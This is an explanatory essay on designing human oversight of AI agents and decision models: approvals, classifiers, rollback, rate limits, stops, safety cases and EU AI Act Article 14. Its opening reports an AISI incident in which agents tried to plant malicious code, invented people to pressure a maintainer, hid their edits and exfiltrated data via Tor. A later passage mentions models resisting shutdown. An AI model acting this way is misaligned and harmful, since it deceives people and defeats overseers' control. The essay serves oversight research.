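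The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own incident sooner. It had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

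On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing agent activity within minutes, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then, the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. Even in an hour, an agent that acts every 2 seconds can take another 1,800 actions.

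Reading every message wasn't a realistic alternative. The 122 runs contained over 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, and at ten seconds each, a person would need almost 15 working weeks to read them. AISI combined automated scanning with expert review after the event.

People outside AISI prevented some of the harm. The project's maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it despite the invented supporters. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases came close and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented harm in them.

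AISI also warns against generalising from so few events under such unusual conditions. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action while an evaluation is running.

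### Fewer and better-informed approvals

The maintainer who refused the malicious code was in a much better position than someone who approves a thousand commands a day. The maintainer had only one proposed change to consider, in a familiar project, and nothing would happen until he or she decided. Overseers could work under similar conditions if agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions.

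Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the 1,000 daily requests, the overseer would have eight decisions to make a day, with an hour for each. The estimate relies on Claude's judgments of single actions, so it may be far off. Even with five times as many decisions, she would have 12 minutes for each.

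Some dangerous requests would no longer reach her. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 requests are dangerous and 8 of those are irreversible. If she sees all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she stops 1.4 on average. If she sees only the irreversible ones, she has to catch 17% of the eight to stop as many. The testers caught about 17% early in their sessions, so she might stop no more than before if the shorter queue only kept her from tiring. To do better, she has to use the extra time and have better information, such as a list of the files that a command will delete. If this raises her catch rate to 50%, she stops four dangerous actions instead of 1.4, all of them irreversible.

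There is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but not necessarily that they caught more danger, since a user may reject a plan because she wants the program to work differently.

The drawback is that someone has to judge correctly in advance which actions are reversible. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but publishing a confidential file isn't, even if the agent takes it down a minute later, because somebody may have copied it. A series of steps can also be irreversible even when each step is reversible on its own.

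Anthropic has chosen to reduce approvals another way, by giving most of them to the classifier. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. On October 22 Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps from the following week. If people miss 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier misses 11%, the agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under the classifier for the same number to get through.

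The classifier did less well on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. An earlier version missed 17% of these, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most misses the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who reviews every action carefully may be safer without auto mode, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

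### Holding changes back and undoing them

With staged commitment, an agent prepares a change that at first takes effect only in part or not at all. It can write code on a separate branch, leave emails in an outbox for ten minutes, or change prices in one shop before the other 200. This delays or limits any harm and gives the overseer longer to notice it. Staging also slows the work, and the agent may base later steps on a change that a person then rejects. Someone also has to inspect each stage. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but nobody checked that every server had received it.

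A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a transfer takes $500 from one account and fails before adding it to another, the database restores the first balance. To undo changes that have already taken effect, the organisation can keep snapshots, which are copies of the earlier state. With hourly snapshots, restoring the latest one loses half an hour of work on average. If nobody notices the error until the evening, restoring the morning's snapshot also removes all the correct work other people did during the day.

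Rollback can only undo changes to the organisation's own systems. Knight couldn't restore its earlier position because its trades had changed what other people owned. It could only sell the unwanted shares at market prices, which produced the loss. Rollback also requires snapshots stored where the agent can't delete them.

Developers have little evidence of how well recovery works for agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, finds much better evidence for the growing range of actions agents can take than for their ability to recover safely from errors. Researchers have often tested recovery only in environments they can reset. A company that plans to rely on rollback should therefore practise restoring its own data and time how long it takes.

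### Limits on speed and access

A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time. It lets an organisation calculate the most it can lose before someone responds:

largest loss = actions per second × largest loss per action × response time in seconds

If an agent can make a payment of up to $50 every 2 seconds and the overseer needs 30 seconds to stop it, she could lose $750. Limiting the agent to one payment a minute reduces this to $50. But 700 copies of the agent, each with its own limit, could still lose $35,000 together, so the limit has to cover their combined payments. Rate limits also slow legitimate work, and they offer no protection when a single command does all the damage, as happened at Replit.

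Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. An agent that can read a live database but not write to it can't delete it, whatever it has misunderstood. This is the only measure here that doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem. It takes a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to predict which permissions each new task may need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps getting stuck, and its users may give it broad access to prevent this. Restricting one account also achieves little if the password to another is in a file the agent can read, as shown by the agent that searched for other credentials after a login error.

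### Stops from outside the system

Asking an agent to stop works only if the agent complies. An organisation can instead cancel the agent's credentials, cut its network connection or shut down the machine it runs on. These methods work even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions or uses one of the few models that kept working after a shutdown warning in experiments.

These measures end the agent's activity but don't remove what it has left elsewhere. At AISI, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. After ending the runs, AISI had to work with GitHub, the website that hosted the code, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people they had contacted. An organisation can do this only if it has a record of the agent's actions that the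 agent can't alter.

A stop can also be automatic, and only an automatic stop is fast enough for a system like Knight's. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The drawback is false alarms. A trading firm that disconnects from the market needlessly loses business and may be left with half-completed trades, so it will be tempted to set the threshold high. If Knight's $2 million limit had been enforced automatically, it would have stopped the faulty orders almost at once, though it might also have stopped some legitimate trading.

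Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can do damage. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, cutting its connection leaves both systems incomplete. Rolling back the unfinished transaction solves this inside one database, but not across two companies' systems. In that case, the designers have to decide beforehand at which points the agent can stop safely, and the overseer may have to let it keep acting until it reaches the next one.

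## Restricting the system or redesigning the oversight

An organisation can respond in three ways when it finds that its oversight rests on a false assumption. It can restrict the system until the assumption holds, for instance by freezing the model, narrowing the cases it handles or limiting what it may do. It can build oversight that works without the assumption. Or it can choose not to use the system. Each response takes staff time and leaves some errors in place, so it helps to compare them as whole designs.

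### One benefits model, two designs

Suppose a welfare agency receives 100,000 applications a year. A caseworker needs half an hour to decide one properly, and caseworkers get 3% wrong. The agency buys a model, trained on past decisions, that recommends approval or refusal. The model gets 4% wrong, and half of those errors are refusals of people who qualify. A caseworker spends three minutes on each recommendation and can override it. (These figures are illustrations, not measurements.)

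This ordinary arrangement takes 5,000 hours a year instead of 50,000. If the caseworkers notice 40% of the model's 4,000 errors and never overturn a correct recommendation, 2,400 errors remain, fewer than the 3,000 they would make without the model. If they notice only 10%, 3,600 remain. The break-even point is 25%. The agency is relying on caseworkers to recognise a wrong recommendation in three minutes, and the experiments with mammograms and permission requests give it reason to doubt that they can.

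To restrict the system, the agency freezes the model and gives it only applicants with a single employer whose declared income matches the tax record. The model can approve these people but can't refuse them, and ordinary software enforces both limits. Say it approves 45,000 applications and gets 1% of them wrong. Caseworkers decide the other 55,000 in full, without a recommendation, which takes 27,500 hours. Because these cases are harder, caseworkers get 4% of them wrong. The total is 2,650 errors.

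The agency saves only half the hours it would have saved with quick checks. The model's 450 errors are overpayments, and the agency may later demand the money back from people who have spent it. If the government changes the income limit, the frozen version will keep applying the old one. People with several jobs or irregular pay always join the slow queue. If the agency can describe the easy cases this precisely, a few written rules might decide them as well as the model. The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer rule-based systems and decision trees for high-stakes decisions, because a reviewer can follow their logic.

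In the second design, the model decides every application, and the agency draws a random 2,000 over the year for full review, so it doesn't rely on anyone spotting errors in passing. Two caseworkers decide each sampled case separately, without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and a third settles any disagreement. The review takes a little over 2,000 hours and should find about 80 errors, which would give an estimated error rate of 4% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 4.9%).

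Correcting those 80 leaves 3,920 errors. Checking the sample is worthwhile only if the agency acts on the pattern it finds. Suppose 5,000 of the applicants are seasonal workers and the model gets 20% of them wrong. The sample will include about 100 of them, with about 20 errors, which is enough to reveal the problem. The next year the agency sends seasonal workers straight to caseworkers. This takes another 2,500 hours, and if the caseworkers get 4% of these cases wrong, the year's total falls to about 3,200.

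A group of 500 applicants would contribute only about ten cases to the sample, too few to judge. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also raises a problem of fairness, since applicants outside the sample may suffer the same error and never find out. They can appeal, but Green (2021) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. People the model wrongly approves have no reason to appeal.

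Several layers of oversight can close some of these gaps. A caseworker hears appeals, an analyst follows refusal rates across groups and months, and a compliance officer checks that caseworkers really can overturn the model. Without that last check, an analyst could mistake a low number of overrides for evidence that the model is working well. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

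### Writing down what safety depends on

An agency that adopts the second design has to explain why it is safe enough. It could do this with a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long produced them. Manheim and Homewood want a similar argument from anyone who relies on people to supervise AI, because having a human in the loop doesn't show that the human can prevent anything. For each oversight measure, they would record when it acts, which risks it covers, what the person does, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it.

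The agency's safety case might use last year's sample as evidence that the model wrongly refuses no more than 3% of eligible applicants. This relies on the assumptions that the income rules haven't changed, that tax records arrive within a month and that seasonal workers make up at most 5% of applicants. The agency can monitor all three assumptions and decide in advance what it will do if one fails. For example, it could decide that if tax records arrive late, the model may keep approving applications but must stop refusing them.

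People can complete a safety case as paperwork without testing whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Monitoring also covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, so it helps to assign someone outside the project to find the missing ones.

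Manheim and Homewood separate control from oversight, though policy documents often treat them as the same thing. They define control as action before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight works through governance or after the event, by detecting failures, repairing them or giving managers an incentive to avoid them. The rule that the model can't refuse anyone is control, and the annual sample is oversight. The sample prevented no errors until the agency rerouted the seasonal workers, which was a new control. This illustrates their claim that oversight can prevent harm only with the help of control.

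They suggest scoring methods by coverage × detection × remediation. The quick check covers every case and detects 40% of the errors, so it scores 40% if caseworkers correct every error it detects. The sample covers 2% of cases and detects nearly all the errors in them, so it scores about 2%. This score is right for this year's errors but omits what the agency learns about next year's, so an agency that chose its methods by this score alone would never sample.

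Whether a measure counts as control or oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A factory inspector who rejects faulty products oversees the production line if the line is treated as a separate system, but she is part of the system's controls if the boundary includes her. Manheim and Homewood accept this and treat the choice of boundary as a management decision. Whether a measure is labelled control or oversight then matters less than the record of what it can stop.

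Their most pessimistic claim is that existing methods may all be inadequate for systems whose risks nobody can list in advance. One reply is that general monitoring sometimes catches problems nobody foresaw, as security monitoring did at the UK AI Security Institute. But detection there took up to three days, so the case supports having such monitoring more than relying on it.

### Deciding not to deploy

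Neither design works if the agency can't tell which cases the model handles well and can't learn the right answers in time to act on them. A model that predicts which families will misuse a grant has this problem, because the agency never finds out whether the families it refused would have misused the money.

Other systems have a faulty rule and shouldn't run. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which operated from 2016 to 2019 and used no machine learning, compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and sent out debt notices. It spread annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights for which she had correctly reported no income. The EDPS describes how performance targets led staff to process the notices without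 proper review. Careful staff could have stopped individual notices, but the averaging would have kept producing false debts.

Declining to deploy also has disadvantages. In the example, the agency goes back to 50,000 hours of work and 3,000 errors a year, and applicants wait longer for an answer.

| Design | Staff hours a year | Errors left a year | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of every recommendation | 5,000 | 2,400 if caseworkers notice 40%, 3,600 if they notice 10% | Errors that look like routine output |
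| Restricted model | 27,500 | 2,650 | Overpayments, rule changes, delays for people with complicated incomes |
| Sampling and layers | About 2,000, then 4,500 | 3,920, then about 3,200 | Applicants outside the sample, small groups |
| No model | 50,000 | 3,000 | Caseworkers' own errors, longer waits |

The totals count an overpayment and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, but a wrongful refusal is worse for someone who can't pay the rent. An agency that cares most about wrongful refusals could combine two of the designs by letting the model approve claims but not refuse them, and checking a sample of its approvals.

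### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green thinks governments have used the promise of a human check to avoid asking whether they should adopt an algorithm at all. He surveyed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the human's discretion, and seven require the human's role to be "meaningful", though none defines the word precisely.

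His first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people the tool recommended for release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. His second objection is that if the check doesn't work, it mainly makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to the person who used it.

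Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, its accuracy matters, and the judge's discretion doesn't make the score accurate. In Detroit, after a wrong facial recognition match led to a man's arrest, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

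Green would allow both human oversight and government algorithms, but subject them to institutional oversight in two stages. An agency first has to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that any human check it relies on is effective. The agency then publishes the justification and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed that justification and a democratic process has approved it.

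Other researchers defend oversight as one imperfect layer among several. Gaube and colleagues treat it as part of a larger risk management system because it can't address every risk, and the EDPS calls it one of several complementary measures. On this view, an overseer who catches a tenth of the errors is still worth having if she doesn't introduce as many by overriding correct decisions.

Whether Green or these defenders are right depends on what would have happened without the overseer. In the benefits example, caseworkers notice only 10% of the model's 4,000 errors. If the agency would have used the model anyway, the caseworkers remove 400 errors. But if the city council approved the model only because a person would check every decision, the alternative was no model and 3,000 errors. With the model and the caseworkers there are 3,600, so the promise of oversight led to 600 more. Defenders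 of the layered view tend to have the first situation in mind, and Green the second. Both occur, and a council can find out which one it is in by asking the agency whether it would run the model without the check.

A weak layer can also weaken the others. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch these errors, but many doctors did not have the time or know the system well enough to challenge it.

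Institutions can fail too, which is the hardest point for Green to answer. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before Robodebt began that averaging income didn't fit the law. An internal justification would therefore not have been enough, which is presumably why Green wants the public to see it. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that goes further by building distrust into the institution. Auditors serve limited terms so that they don't grow too close to the agency, several people share each decision, people can challenge the outcome in court, and the organisation publishes its tests of how well its overseers perform. Approval beforehand has another weakness, in that it describes the system only as it was on the day of approval, and regular tests help with this too.

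Green's evidence is mostly about people accepting or overriding single predictions in ordinary working conditions. He accepts that better design may help, but says how much is an open question. He doubts that it can solve the problem, and cites Bainbridge's point about asking people to check a machine that outperforms them.

### Agents designed around the overseer

Restrictions and sampling do little for the person overseeing the system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they want developers to treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's capabilities. They add that employers must also change the overseer's job.

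Suppose the welfare agency replaces its model with an agent that collects documents, writes to employers and drafts decisions. Under these proposals, the caseworker would record her own view before seeing the draft. The agent would finish a logical unit of work, such as all the income checks for one household, before presenting it, so that she could judge related actions together. Before she approved a refusal, the software would prompt her to state the assumption her approval rests on. Software would also check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether the sums add up. The welfare agency would plan breaks, share long cases among several people, drop any target for cases closed, and make sure nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving.

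The agency could also watch for signs that reviewing has become a formality. A caseworker's attention may be fading if she spends less and less time on each case but approves the same share, if she no longer spends extra time on complicated cases, or if she no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Caseworkers who know what the agency measures may also learn to leave a file open for the expected number of minutes.

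They reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. That is fair, but it shows only that adapting may be harder, not that people won't adapt. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that such tools can't fix fatigue or a badly designed job. The third is that training agents on people's preferences will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that such training would inherit the weaknesses of tired reviewers.

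Anthropic's test of permission requests is a tougher challenge to the case for redesign. The classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, so a company might reasonably spend its money on a classifier instead of redesigning the overseer's job. But the testers were working through the kind of long queue of separate requests that Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would replace, so their catch rate is weak evidence of how people would do with a better design. The user is also well placed to correct the classifier when it wrongly assumes her consent. Still, the case for the redesign depends heavily on whether it would raise people's catch rate to 30% or 80%, which this test can't show.

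### Whether redesigned oversight reduces harm

None of these proposals comes with a test of whether the whole regime reduces harm. Green argues from existing research, as do Manheim and Homewood. Mitchell and colleagues leave the evaluation of their measures to future work. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use a template for planning oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it in the hiring case revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding this flaw on paper is useful, but it doesn't show that fewer applicants were treated unfairly.

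More evidence exists on individual parts of an oversight regime. Asking people to decide before they see an AI's suggestion reduces overreliance in experiments. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The EDPS summarises a less encouraging study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An agency therefore shouldn't expect caseworkers to filter out discrimination that saves it money.

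The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which AI-supported screening found more cancers with fewer readings, comes closest to testing a redesigned oversight regime. Its results support changing how people and AI divide the work. The trial didn't vary public justification, compliance officers or safety cases, so it provides no evidence about them.

A welfare agency could run a trial by randomly assigning some offices to quick checks and others to sampling and layers. Independent reviewers would then decide a random set of cases from each group. Suppose the error rate is 4% under one design and 3.2% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the reviewers would need about 8,500 cases from each group. At an hour per case, that is 17,000 hours, more than three times the hours the quick checks take in a year. The reviewers would need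 even more cases if errors cluster by office. The time required may be one reason such trials are rare.

### Article 14 and the seven assumptions

The high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act covers include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The Act's duties fall on providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and on deployers, who use it. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło works through the relevant provisions in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. Set against the seven assumptions, Article 14 looks like this:

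| Clause | What it requires | Assumption it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) and (2) | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Known conditions |
| 14(3) | Measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which the provider builds in or specifies for the deployer | None directly |
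| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Recognisable errors, and a specification to judge them by |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Independent judgement |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Recognisable errors |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervention that works |
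| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Intervention that works |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, before anyone acts on it | Independent judgement |

Article 14 doesn't address whether a system's outputs are repeatable, whether it remains the system that was approved, or whether it behaves the same when people are watching. Nor does it require the system to hand over unfamiliar cases. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, comes closer by calling for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene, but only "where appropriate". The clauses on intervention don't specify how much time the overseer must have, so a provider could supply a working stop button that nobody can reach before the harm is done. It would be hard to call that oversight effective, which the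 first clause requires it to be. The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of it, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

Wojdyło argues that the right to reverse an output, if it stood alone, would amount to a ban on high-risk systems with irreversible outputs. He reads it instead as part of a choice between reviewing outputs before or after they take effect. If people can undo an output, the deployer may review selected decisions afterwards, such as those that someone has challenged. Otherwise, a person has to be able to examine every case before the output takes effect. His example is software that watches thousands of students during an exam and can expel one for cheating. Missing the exam can't be undone, so a person must look at the incident before the student is expelled.

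On this reading, the sampling design is lawful for a benefits model only if the model's decisions are reversible. A wrongful refusal is formally reversible because the agency can pay arrears, but the payment doesn't undo an eviction that the refusal caused. The restricted design avoids this problem because the model can approve claims but not refuse them.

Wojdyło also found that the Act never explicitly requires deployers to oversee the system, although it tells them to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. He concludes from the Act's purpose that they must oversee it, and that "appropriate and proportionate" oversight may be less intensive but cannot be absent. A deployer may use other software to help the human overseer, but not to replace her.

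Article 15 fills some of the gaps. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This requirement concerns the level of performance, so a system that answers the same question differently on different days could still comply. Article 15 also allows systems to keep learning in use, but their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. This covers a benefits model that learns from its own past refusals, but not a caseworker whose knowledge of the model's weak spots is out of date.

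Under Article 43, a change to a learning system doesn't require a new conformity assessment if the provider specified the change at the initial assessment. This rule resembles the change plans that American regulators accept for medical devices, and it is more permissive than the European aviation regulator's proposal to keep continuous learning out of safety-related systems.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as benefits, employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

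In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* notes that they are not binding. Under the draft, a provider can't escape the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, and several connected agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system. The first rule addresses a weakness that Green found in laws against "solely" automated decisions, which an agency can avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the result. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, but it does not seem to have published any specifically on human oversight.

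Lawmakers have largely left the details to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) counted three standards available as drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None covered human oversight, and most of the others were still in preparation. Manheim and Homewood worry that lawmakers have left it to such bodies to define what makes oversight meaningful. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also called for more openness about how the standards are written, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Without a standard on oversight, each provider has to work out for itself what evidence would show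 that a person can oversee its system effectively.
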